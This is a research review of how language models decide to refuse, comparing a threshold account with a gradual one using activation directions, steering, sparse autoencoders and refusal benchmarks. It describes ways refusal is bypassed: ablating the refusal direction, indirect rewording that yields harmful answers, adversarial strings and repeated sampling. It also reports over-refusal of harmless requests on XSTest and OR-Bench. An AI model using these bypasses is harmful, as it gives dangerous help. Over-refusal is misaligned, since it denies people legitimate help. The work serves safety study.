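# Refusal as a Threshold over Partly Activated Harmful Concepts in Language Models

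## How language models represent harm and decide to refuse

Companies train chat assistants built on large language models to refuse some requests. Researchers can measure a graded signal inside a model of how harmful a request seems. This has suggested a simple account of refusal, in which the model refuses when the signal passes a *threshold* and answers when it stays below. If that account is right, a user could get dangerous help with a request that evokes a harmful concept only weakly. Other accounts fit some of the same facts. The chance of refusal might rise smoothly with the signal instead of jumping at a threshold. Recognising harm and refusing might be separate steps. Or refusal might depend on many specific concepts, such as weapons or fraud, rather than a single measure of harm.

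In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and had a language model write each one at three levels of *explicitness*, meaning how plainly a request states its aim, while keeping the aim fixed. In the example used as a pattern for the rewriting, the blunt form demands a plan for robbing an elderly woman without getting caught, and the indirect form asks how a character in a story might quietly take advantage of an elderly neighbour. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight chat model from Google, answered 12 of the 647 requests in their blunt form and 340 in their indirect form. Most of those answers were harmful even when graders judged them against the original request. Because the aim was the same in both forms, the difference must lie in what the model computed from the wording.

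### Activations and where to read them

A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands long. The lists pass through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer adds to a token's list in two steps. The *attention* step adds information from that token and the ones before it, and the second step adds the result of a calculation on that token alone. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an *activation*. It is a vector, so one can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

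Each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so activations early in a request contain no information about how the request ends. The natural place to read activations is therefore at the few fixed marker tokens that chat models have between the user's request and the reply. By the last of these, the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, read activations at the token just before the reply and treat it as the model's "decision state". The best position varies between models, though. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which studies refusal in multiple-choice questions, uses the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B and the fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B. This makes raw numbers from different studies hard to compare.

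### Directions, projection and difference in means

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space. A *direction* is a line along which some property varies, so that moving an activation one way along it means more of the property and moving it the other way means less. The usual recipe for finding one is *difference in means*. Researchers run the model on a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, record the activation $x(t)$ for each request $t$ at the same layer and position, average each set, and subtract:

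$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

The vector $r$ runs from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat{r}$, which has the same direction and length one. The *projection* of a request's activation $x$ onto that direction is the dot product $\hat{r} \cdot x$, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

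Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, with harmless requests averaging (1, 1) and harmful ones (4, 5). Then $r$ = (3, 4), its length is 5, and $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmless average projects to 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the harmful average to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. A vaguely worded request with activation (3, 2) projects to 3.4, which is 40% of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one. This is *partial activation*, in which the harmful concept is present but weaker than in a plainly harmful request. A model that refused everything above 4 would answer this request. A different request at (5, 0.5) also projects to 3.4, because projection discards the part of an activation at right angles to $\hat{r}$. Two requests can therefore have the same projection and still differ in ways that affect the model.

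A direction's meaning depends on which two sets of prompts are contrasted to find it. Contrasting harmful with harmless requests, whether or not the model refuses them, gives a *harmfulness direction*, and a request's projection onto it is its *harm reading*. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* instead contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. The two contrasts are nearly the same on ordinary test prompts, because models refuse almost everything in the harmful set. Only later experiments separated harmfulness from refusal.

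A projection shows only that a signal and a behaviour are correlated. To test whether one causes the other, researchers change the activation and observe the model's behaviour. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to an activation. In the example, adding $r$ to the harmless average (1, 1) moves it to the harmful average (4, 5). *Ablation* removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction, which makes the projection zero and leaves the parts at right angles to the direction unchanged.

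### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used these tools for the experiment that most later work starts from. They studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which gave a candidate vector for every layer and marker token after the request. They then used 32 more instructions of each kind to pick the *refusal direction*, the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while disturbing other behaviour the least.

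Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from a separate test set. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe responses. Adding the direction increased refusals on 100 harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, a steered Gemma 7B declined, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

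The direction is more clearly necessary for refusal in some models than in others. On a second set of harmful requests, removing it from Llama 2 7B bypassed refusal in 79.9% of cases without the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's words), but in only 22.6% with it, according to a classifier. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Removal was fairly specific to refusal. The largest model in each family stayed within 1.5 points of its earlier scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, although scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 points. That test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics that models refuse.

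One smaller experiment bears more directly on the idea of a threshold. In the smallest Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues added to harmful requests a string of text known to defeat refusal. The requests' alignment with the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless requests, whereas random strings of the same length left it high. This fits the idea that the model stops refusing when the signal falls below a threshold, but the experiment used only one string on one model, and the team presented the result as preliminary.

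The main experiments compare a model without the direction to one with the direction added at full strength, so they do not show whether refusal rises suddenly or gradually as the signal grows. The team also left open what the direction represents, which might be harm, danger, or something without a simple name. They described the work as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract such a direction, and warned that the findings might not apply to larger proprietary models. Later research has found more structure than a single direction. Joad and colleagues, for example, extracted geometrically distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, yet steering along any of them raised refusals in much the same way.

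### Features and their strengths

Difference in means squeezes everything that separates two sets of requests into one line. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into many parts instead. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to compress activations and rebuild them while keeping most of its internal units at zero for any given input, as *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes it. For an activation $h$, it computes

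$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are tables of learned weights and $f$ is the function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one *feature*, and each feature has its own direction in activation space. The rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its strength. Because the network keeps so few features active at once, many of them turn out to have a meaning that a person can recognise. One request might activate a feature for fraud strongly and a feature for weapons not at all, where a single harm reading would give only a total.

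In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found features that mediate refusal in two open chat models. They checked the features' causal effect by intervening on them across several sets of harmful requests.

The method can miss weak signals. To find features related to refusal, Joad and colleagues took the share of refused harmful prompts on which a feature was active at all, subtracted the share of answered harmless prompts on which it was active, and kept the ten features with the largest difference. A barely active feature therefore counted the same as one at full strength. Their JumpReLU autoencoders also set any feature strength below a learned cut-off to zero, so a faint trace of a harmful concept could be present in the model's activation but missing from the list of features.

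### Over-refusal

*Over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, limits how cautious a developer can make a model. If refusal works by a threshold, setting it low enough to detect faint signs of harm will also make the model refuse harmless requests that carry the same signs.

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, in ten types such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and video games. They made small edits to these to produce 200 unsafe questions, so that a model couldn't get a perfect score by answering everything. For example, they changed "kill a Python process" (stop a program) to "kill a person". Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. Röttger and colleagues attributed these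 refusals to oversensitivity to particular words, because models seemed to react to "kill" without taking in the rest of the sentence.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* automatically. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful prompts and reworked them into safe ones that still looked suspicious, and a panel of three other models voted on which were really safe. The benchmark has 80,000 safe prompts in ten categories, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts for comparison. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing the harmful prompts and refusing the hard safe ones was 0.89. Most models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more safe ones, which is roughly what one would see if developers had mainly moved the threshold for refusal and had done less to improve how well models distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones. The absolute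 refusal rates on the hard subset mean little, however, because Cui and colleagues built it from prompts that several leading models had already refused.

The older test, XSTest, now elicits little over-refusal from current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent commercial models consistently refused only 0.4 to 2.8% of its prompts. The study also shows that headline refusal rates can include prompts blocked before they reach the model. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from a filter and is not evidence about the model's own activations.

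### How studies label a refusal

The easiest way to count refusals is to search each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", as Arditi and colleagues did for their refusal score. This method can both overcount and undercount refusals. Röttger and colleagues found that a phrase search marked GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with condolences. On XSTest's unsafe questions, human readers classed 23.5% of an unmoderated Mistral model's responses as full refusals and 12.5% as partial refusals, while the phrase search detected only 7.5% in total. Models can also avoid a subject without using any stock phrase. *Refusal Steering* (2025) documents Chinese models that responded to politically sensitive questions by changing the topic, leaving facts out or repeating official narratives.

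Many studies now have a second language model judge each response, but this is not always better than searching for refusal phrases. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 usually found less over-refusal in fine-tuned models than a phrase search did, and it keeps the phrase search for XSTest, where earlier work had checked it against human annotators. Judges also need rules for the many responses that fall between a flat refusal and a full answer. Cui and colleagues even call refusal "a false binary". Studies classify these responses differently. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts both vague deflections and on-topic answers stripped of usable details as refusals, while Karne labels deflections separately. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biological risk, counts a substantive answer as a non-refusal even if it includes warnings or is only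 partly complete, and counts a block by the developer's filter as a refusal. These differences explain some of the disagreement between refusal rates.

The larger trap is to read "did not refuse" as "gave dangerous help". Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a scoring method around the difference. (A *jailbreak* is an attempt to get past a model's refusals.) A judge model decides whether the response is a refusal, rates how specific and how convincing it is, rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and combines them:

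$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

This method gives a score of zero to refusals and to willing answers with no content. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1, it overstated harmful help by 0.01 on average, while a phrase search overstated it by 0.48. The phrase search also ranked the jailbreaks in roughly the wrong order, partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers worse.

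*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap for attacks that rely on translation. A phrase search counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), which would suggest that refusal had almost completely failed, while a judge using the StrongREJECT criteria counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read the final responses from one of the three models and found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English.

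A model may also refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. The activations before the first word of the reply are the same each time, but the model normally picks each word partly at random. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^K$, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B a hundred times each, and their judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Results therefore depend heavily on how many samples a study draws. Karne drew eight responses per request and counted the request as answered if any of them complied, so the 340 indirect requests in the opening case include some that the model refused on most tries.

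## The case that refusal is a threshold on perceived harm

The threshold account needs only a cut-off and a score for how harmful a request seems. It would explain the gap between blunt and indirect wording in Karne's experiment by the score each wording gets.

### The rule and its two versions

Write $z_i(x)$ for the strength of harm-related feature $i$ in a request $x$, and $w_i$ for the weight of that feature. The model computes a score $s(x)$ and refuses when $s(x) > t$, where $t$ is the threshold. There are two natural ways to compute the score:

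$$s_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i(x) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i\, w_i\, z_i(x)$$

Under the sum version, several faint signs of harm can add up to a refusal, while under the maximum version only the strongest sign counts. The numbers in this table are invented. The threshold is 1, and every harmful feature has a weight of 1. The last row adds a feature with a weight of −1 for harmless context, such as the programming setting of "kill a Python process".

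| Feature strengths | Sum | Strongest | Sum version | Maximum version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | answers | answers |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | refuses | refuses |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | refuses | answers |
| 1.1, plus harmless context at 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | answers | refuses |

Under either version, the model answers the request in the first row, even though three harmful concepts are partly active in it. The versions give different results for the last two rows. If refusal depends on the maximum, a user can touch faintly on any number of harmful subjects and still get an answer. If it depends on the sum, those faint references can add up to a refusal, but a harmless history of organised crime might also touch on enough of the same subjects to cross the threshold. The sum version also lets harmless context offset a strong sign of harm, which the maximum version does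 not.

Experiments that use a single harm direction test the sum version, whether or not the researchers put it that way. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, projecting a sparse autoencoder's rebuilt activation onto the harmfulness direction $\hat{r}$ gives

$$\hat{r} \cdot \sum_i z_i d_i = \sum_i (\hat{r} \cdot d_i)\, z_i$$

which is the sum version with $w_i = \hat{r} \cdot d_i$. So a harm reading is already a weighted sum of features, and each feature's weight is how closely its direction lines up with harmfulness. No projection onto one direction can compute a maximum.

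*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) expresses a judgment of harm in almost the same form. The formula takes a weighted sum of features such as topic, requested act and context, and passes it through an S-shaped function whose output lies between 0 and 1. Because that function always rises, a cut-off on its output is equivalent to a cut-off on the sum. The paper uses the formula to analyse harm detectors, though, and does not claim that models refuse this way.

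Engineers have built threshold rules around models, which at least shows that the idea is workable. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) adds a refusal direction only when a prompt's similarity to a harm direction passes a set value. Across seven models, this raised refusals of harmful prompts and left refusals of harmless ones largely unchanged, whereas adding it to every prompt raised both. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) sets its threshold two standard deviations above the average reading for harmless prompts, so about 97.5% of them stay below it. Engineers supplied the threshold in both systems, so neither is evidence that a model has one of its own.

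### What the rule predicts

If the rule is right, a single score should rank harmless prompts lowest, harmful prompts that the model answers in the middle, and refused prompts highest. If the rule is strict, the scores of refused and answered prompts should not overlap.

Experiments on larger models give the ordering some support. In Karne's experiment on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, readings along a refusal direction averaged 2.5 to 3.1 for harmful requests the model answered and 6.3 to 8.3 for those it refused, while 99% of harmless requests fell below 3.44. But the answered and refused groups overlapped. At one level of explicitness, 27% of the answered requests were above 3.44 and 6% of the refused ones were below it. That cutoff comes from harmless requests only, so one fitted to refusals might separate the two groups better. In an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, *Refusal Steering*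 found a correlation of up to 0.835 between projection and a measure of how confidently the model refused. A correlation that high is consistent with either a threshold or a smooth rise.

The rule also makes a prediction about steering. Suppose the score is the projection onto a direction of length one. Adding $\alpha$ times that direction raises the score by $\alpha$, so the smallest push that brings a request to the threshold is

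$$\alpha^*(x) = t - s(x)$$

With a threshold of $t = 1$, a harmful request at 0.9 needs a push of just over 0.1 to be refused, and a harmless one at 0.1 needs just over 0.9. Refusal should switch on abruptly when the push reaches that size. A moderate push should therefore make the model refuse many of the harmful requests it had answered, but few harmless ones.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found this pattern in a multilingual model, using prompts in Indic languages. The same push along a harm direction produced refusals for 65% of the harmful prompts that the model had answered, but for only 4% of harmless prompts. A random direction of equal size flipped about 13%. These results use the push strength that gave the best contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, which probably inflates the gap a little, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. The result shows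 that answered harmful prompts tend to be closer to refusal than harmless ones, but not that there is a sharp threshold. If refusal became gradually more likely as perceived harm increased, prompts that started with higher perceived harm would also be refused more often after the same push.

Worryingly, the rule predicts that the model will answer requests just below $t$ in full, even though it has detected nearly enough harm to refuse. The rule doesn't predict whether these answers will be dangerous, which depends on whether the model can still infer what the user wants from the wording that lowered the score.

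### Mann and colleagues' experiments

The most direct argument for the threshold account is a student project, *Refusal Is More Than A Single Direction*. In it, Mann, Caspary and colleagues propose that harmfulness triggers refusal once it passes a certain level, and that jailbreaks work by pushing harmful prompts below that level. The paper is undated, but the web page *Previous Winners* lists it as the third-place project for spring 2025. It was produced in Impact Research Groups, which Arcadia Impact's *Mentoring for IRG* describes as an eight-week student programme.

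The main experiments used Gemma 3 4B, a small open chat model. Mann and colleagues took harmful requests from a variant of the StrongREJECT set and used another language model to write harmless ones with a matching structure. They put both kinds inside two published jailbreak formats. Within each format they changed only the request, so that differences in activations would reflect the request and not the format. Gemma refused 67% of the harmful requests in one format and 53% in the other.

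To find a harmfulness direction $\psi$, they used *Fisher's linear discriminant*, a refinement of difference in means:

$$\psi \propto S_w^{-1}\,(\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}})$$

Here $\mu_{\text{harm}}$ and $\mu_{\text{benign}}$ are the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and $S_w$ measures how much activations vary within each group. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot among requests of the same kind. In the earlier two-number example, the difference in means was (3, 4). If the first number has a variance of 4 within each group and the second has a variance of 1, Fisher's method gives (0.75, 4), which puts most of the weight on the second number.

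A standard method for plotting high-dimensional data separated harmful from harmless prompts, but did not clearly separate refused from answered ones. Projecting onto $\psi$ separated those two groups better. Harmless prompts clustered at low readings, answered harmful prompts at middle readings and refused prompts at high readings. The separation was fairly clear for one jailbreak format, but the three groups partly overlapped for the other. Mann and colleagues attribute the overlap to a smaller and noisier dataset.

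They also compared two directions with $\psi$ using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A "pure harm" direction, from harmless prompts to answered harmful ones, had a cosine of 0.91. A refusal direction, from answered harmful prompts to refused ones, had a cosine of 0.46. They concluded that harmfulness and refusal are different. That seems right, although 0.46 is still a substantial overlap in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions have a cosine close to 0.

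Next they steered the model by adding $\psi$. A moderate amount made it refuse a question about baking cookies on the grounds of potential harm, and too much made it repeat words associated with harm. To find where refusal begins, they ran a binary search between a strength that produced a refusal and one that did not. In the cookie example, the model complied at $\alpha = 2.70$ and refused at 2.71. They report seeing no intermediate behaviour, however finely they searched.

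Finally, they measured each harmful request with and without one of the jailbreak formats. The reading generally fell when the model went on to answer and rose when it refused. This is some of their better evidence because it links a change in the reading to the outcome for the same underlying request.

### How strong the evidence is

The three-way ordering is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method partly builds it in. Let $f$ be the share of harmful prompts that the model refused. The average harmful activation is a mix of the refused and answered averages, so

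$$\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} = (\mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}) + f\,(\mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}})$$

The first term is the pure harm direction and the second is $f$ times the refusal direction. With $f = 0.67$, the "harmfulness" direction includes two thirds of the difference between refused and answered prompts. Refused prompts would then tend to score higher even if perceived harm had nothing to do with refusal. The two cosines are consistent with this. They correspond to angles of about 24 and 63 degrees, which add up to 87, and blending two perpendicular directions would give a sum of 90. The comparison is only approximate, since the cosines are averages over layers and Fisher's method distorts the angles. Because steering along $\psi$ changes harm and refusal together, steering along the pure harm direction would have been a cleaner test.

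The position of the reading raises a related problem. The histograms use the final layer at the final input token, where the model computes the first word of its reply. A high reading there might reflect a decision to refuse that the model has already made. Mishra and colleagues measured how often a refused harmful prompt scores higher than an answered one in 15 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The typical figure was 90% at the last token before the reply, but 71% at the last token of the user's request. At the later position, readings from the final layers tracked each model's decisions nearly as closely as its probability of opening with a refusal did. The 71% figure still supports the ordering, but it is far below the 100% that a clean threshold would produce.

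Mann and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. They checked 100 responses and found few errors, but when Mishra and colleagues audited 135 replies to harmful prompts, all of which a phrase search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. If the same is true of Gemma 3 4B, much of the middle group consists of partial refusals. Intermediate harm readings would then accompany partial refusals, which would be evidence for a gradual response.

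The labels also leave the most worrying prediction untested, because nobody graded whether the answers below the threshold were useful. Some steering results are evidence against it. When Mann and colleagues steered a bomb-making request far down the harm direction, the model stopped refusing but often produced incoherent text. In some trials it wrote about audio cables or firework safety. Steering a model until it no longer represents a request as harmful may also leave it unable to process the request well enough to help, though this may not apply when the user's wording causes the change.

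The steering evidence consists mostly of individual examples, with no refusal rates at each steering strength. Mann and colleagues say that tests on two Gemma 2 models, GPT-Neo and a small Qwen model gave consistent results, but give no figures. GPT-Neo is an odd choice because its developers did not train it to refuse. The largest of the five models has 9 billion parameters.

### Where the abruptness comes from

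A binary search will find a boundary whether or not the model has a threshold. If there are only two labels and the endpoints differ, repeatedly halving the interval must converge on a point where the label changes. A phrase search also has no label for partial refusals, so it could not have detected intermediate behaviour.

The way a model picks words can also make a gradual change look like a step. Suppose the chance of opening with a refusal is 49.9% at steering strength $\alpha = 2.70$ and 50.1% at 2.71. A model that always picks the likeliest opening will answer at the first strength and refuse at the second, though its internal state has barely changed. Random sampling can mislead too. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) points out that a concept's probability can change for some time while its words remain too unlikely to appear in samples.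 Distinguishing a step from a gradual change therefore requires measuring probabilities or drawing many replies at each strength. Studies that do this for other behaviours, such as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), tend to find smooth S-shaped curves.

Mann and colleagues suggest that the abruptness comes from *gated activation functions*. In the second step of each layer, many models multiply pairs of numbers, and one number in each pair acts as a gate on the other. Changes in the input have little effect while the gate is nearly closed, and pass through once it opens. This could produce a threshold, but the team left the search for the units responsible to future work. The gate in Gemma models is also a smooth function, so a single unit opens gradually, and a sharp switch would need very large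 weights or many units opening together. Gating alone also cannot explain why refusal in particular would be abrupt, because these models use the same kind of unit in everything they do.

Two other explanations would make refusal look abrupt without any special threshold on harm. *Steering Externalities* (2026) proposes that the first few words of a reply act as an early gate, because each later word follows from them. A small change in the odds of opening with a refusal would then produce a completely different reply. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) considers the more general possibility that the output barely changes within certain regions of activation space but changes rapidly at their borders.

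A pure threshold rule cannot explain the effect of very strong steering. In two small Qwen3 models, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that refusals of unsafe requests rose with steering strength, peaked, and then fell to near zero. A large push probably disrupts the model's processing in general, which would also explain the repetitive text in Mann and colleagues' examples. This is more a limit of steering as a method than an argument against the rule, but it means only moderate pushes are informative.

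### One threshold or many

Mann and colleagues found that the strength needed to cause a refusal "varies greatly between prompts". A single threshold would produce this variation. Since $\alpha^* = t - s(x)$, prompts that start at different scores need different strengths to reach the threshold. Mann and colleagues give much the same explanation. If the total reading at the moment of refusal, $s(x) + \alpha^*(x)$, is the same for every prompt, there is one threshold.

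The paper is not entirely consistent about whether the threshold is the same for every prompt. The main text refers to jailbreaks that lower perceived harm below "that prompt's tipping point", which suggests that each prompt has its own threshold. But the appendix reports that every tested prompt tipped at a nearly constant projection, which suggests a single threshold for all of them. The appendix's claim is the paper's most important one for the threshold account, but it is reported without the number of prompts, the projection values or their spread.

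One worked example in the appendix doesn't fit the threshold account well. Mann and colleagues asked the model to describe its mental state in five emojis, and steered it further along the harm direction at each step. The emojis became gloomier over many steps before the model refused, so the replies changed gradually even if refusal did not. The paper prints a number beside each reply without explaining it. If these numbers are harm readings, no single cut-off fits, because the model complied at 39.9 and refused at 29.2. The refusal was also unusual, because the model objected that it is an AI without mental states and did not mention harm.

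Suppose that the tipping point does differ between prompts. A threshold that can take any value for any prompt explains nothing, because one can always pick a value after seeing whether the model refused. The idea regains some content if the threshold varies for a reason. Let it be $t_0 + b(x)$, where $b(x)$ depends on something measurable, such as how helpful or familiar the request seems. The model then refuses when

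$$s(x) > t_0 + b(x), \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad s(x) - b(x) > t_0$$

A moving threshold on harm is thus the same rule as a fixed threshold on a score that includes something besides harm. Whether there is one threshold depends on what the score includes, so the useful question is whether the harm reading is the whole score or only one term in it. Part of any apparent variation in the threshold might also be a measurement artefact, because models rescale activations before each step of processing, and the same raw projection therefore has less effect in a long activation vector than in a short one.

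Causal tests suggest that perceived harm is only part of what determines refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, took matched pairs of requests, copied internal activity from one request into the other, and measured how far this moved the model along its refusal direction. Copying only the activity along a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the full effect in OLMo-3-7B, across 42 pairs, and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, copying a broader set of moral content raised the figure to 85%, so what the harm direction missed there seems to be largely moral. In OLMo-3, the broader moral content added nothing, and about three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral content that the paper measured. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of requests at the top of a scale of harmful intent. A threshold on harm alone is therefore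 an incomplete description of both models, though it fits Llama better than OLMo-3.

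## The case that refusal rises gradually with harm

Models sometimes refuse a harmful request on one attempt and answer it on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open chat models 20 times each, at four *temperatures* (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same kind of response every time. Under a strict threshold, a model would respond the same way every time, because the activations at the end of the request are the same on every attempt. On the gradual account, the harm signal always sets a probability of refusal, which rises smoothly as the signal grows.

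The least stable requests were borderline ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright requests got the same label on fewer than 16 of the 20 attempts, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did. But Larsen did not measure a harm signal inside the models, and some of the changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer. The results therefore suggest that chance affects some refusals, but they can't show that perceived harm determines the probability of refusal.

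### Why a smooth rise is plausible

A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, where a reply can open only with a refusal or an answer, the probability of refusal is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_R - u_A)/T}}$$

where $u_R$ and $u_A$ are the scores of the two openings and $T$ is the temperature. If perceived harm steadily raises $u_R - u_A$, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, quickly around 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

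Some theory supports a steady rise. For a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that steering at strength $\alpha$ multiplies each word's probability by $e^{\alpha M}$, where $M$ is a constant for that word, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Each unit of steering therefore changes the *log-odds* of refusal, the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of refusing and answering, by a fixed amount $k$. Bigelow and colleagues made a similar assumption for Llama 3.1 8B, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had not used for fitting. However, their questions were about taking on a persona, not about refusal.

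A smooth curve can look sudden if $k$ is large. Raising the chance of refusal from 5% to 95% takes an increase of about 5.9 in the log-odds, or $5.9/k$ units of steering. To fit the jump between strengths of 2.70 and 2.71 in Mann and colleagues' cookie example, $k$ would have to be about 590, and the odds of refusing the unsteered request would be around $e^{-1600}$, which is implausibly small. Either the log-odds jump in that model, or a gentler rise looked like a jump because of the decoding method.

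### The effect of a single word

The most thorough evidence for a gradual rise comes from *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026), which tested eight open chat models with up to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 4 and Phi-4 families. In most tests, each model gave ten replies per prompt, and a language model judged whether each reply contained a sentence declining the request. On 130 harmful prompts that every model had answered at least some of the time, adding one unrelated harm word to the end raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

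To find out what harm words have in common, they crossed 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair had a harm word and a neutral word of matched length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For every prompt $p$ and pair $w$, they appended each word in turn, read the activation $h$ just before the reply, and subtracted:

$$D_{pw} = h_{pw}^{\text{harm}} - h_{pw}^{\text{neutral}}$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share, including the prompt itself and the oddity of a stray word at the end. They then split the differences into four parts:

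$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference over all combinations, $A_p$ is how far prompt $p$ departs from that average, $B_w$ is the same for word pair $w$, and $I_{pw}$ is what is specific to the combination. In Qwen3.5-4B, at one of the two token positions measured, $\mu$ made up 30% of the squared size of the differences, $A_p$ 32%, $B_w$ 15% and $I_{pw}$ 23%. The part shared by all harm words was therefore twice as large, in squared size, as the part that differed between words.

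The line along $\mu$ is the shared direction. On prompts and words not used to find it, harm words moved the activation the expected way in 95% of cases. Larger movements also went with larger rises in refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 after Zhang and colleagues removed the average effects of each prompt and word. In the other models, each with its own direction, a comparable correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.77.

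They tested causation by steering each model with multiples of its own $\mu$. Adding $1.5\mu$ to the original prompts raised refusal by 4 points in Llama and by up to 39 in Qwen3.5-2B. Subtracting $1.5\mu$ from the prompts with an added harm word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points. In every model, half as much steering moved refusal the same way but less. Random directions of equal size changed refusal by at most 2 points. Random directions still had less effect than $\mu$ when the team enlarged them until they disturbed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as $\mu$ did.

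This shows that refusal rises with the dose, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the rise. With only zero, half and full doses, a curve that jumped somewhere between half and full would also pass the test. The team also tested nine further doses on Qwen3.5-4B, using the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. Refusal fell steadily from 88.6% without steering to 67.1% at a dose of −3, and rose to 94.8% at +1.5, with no sign of a sudden jump.

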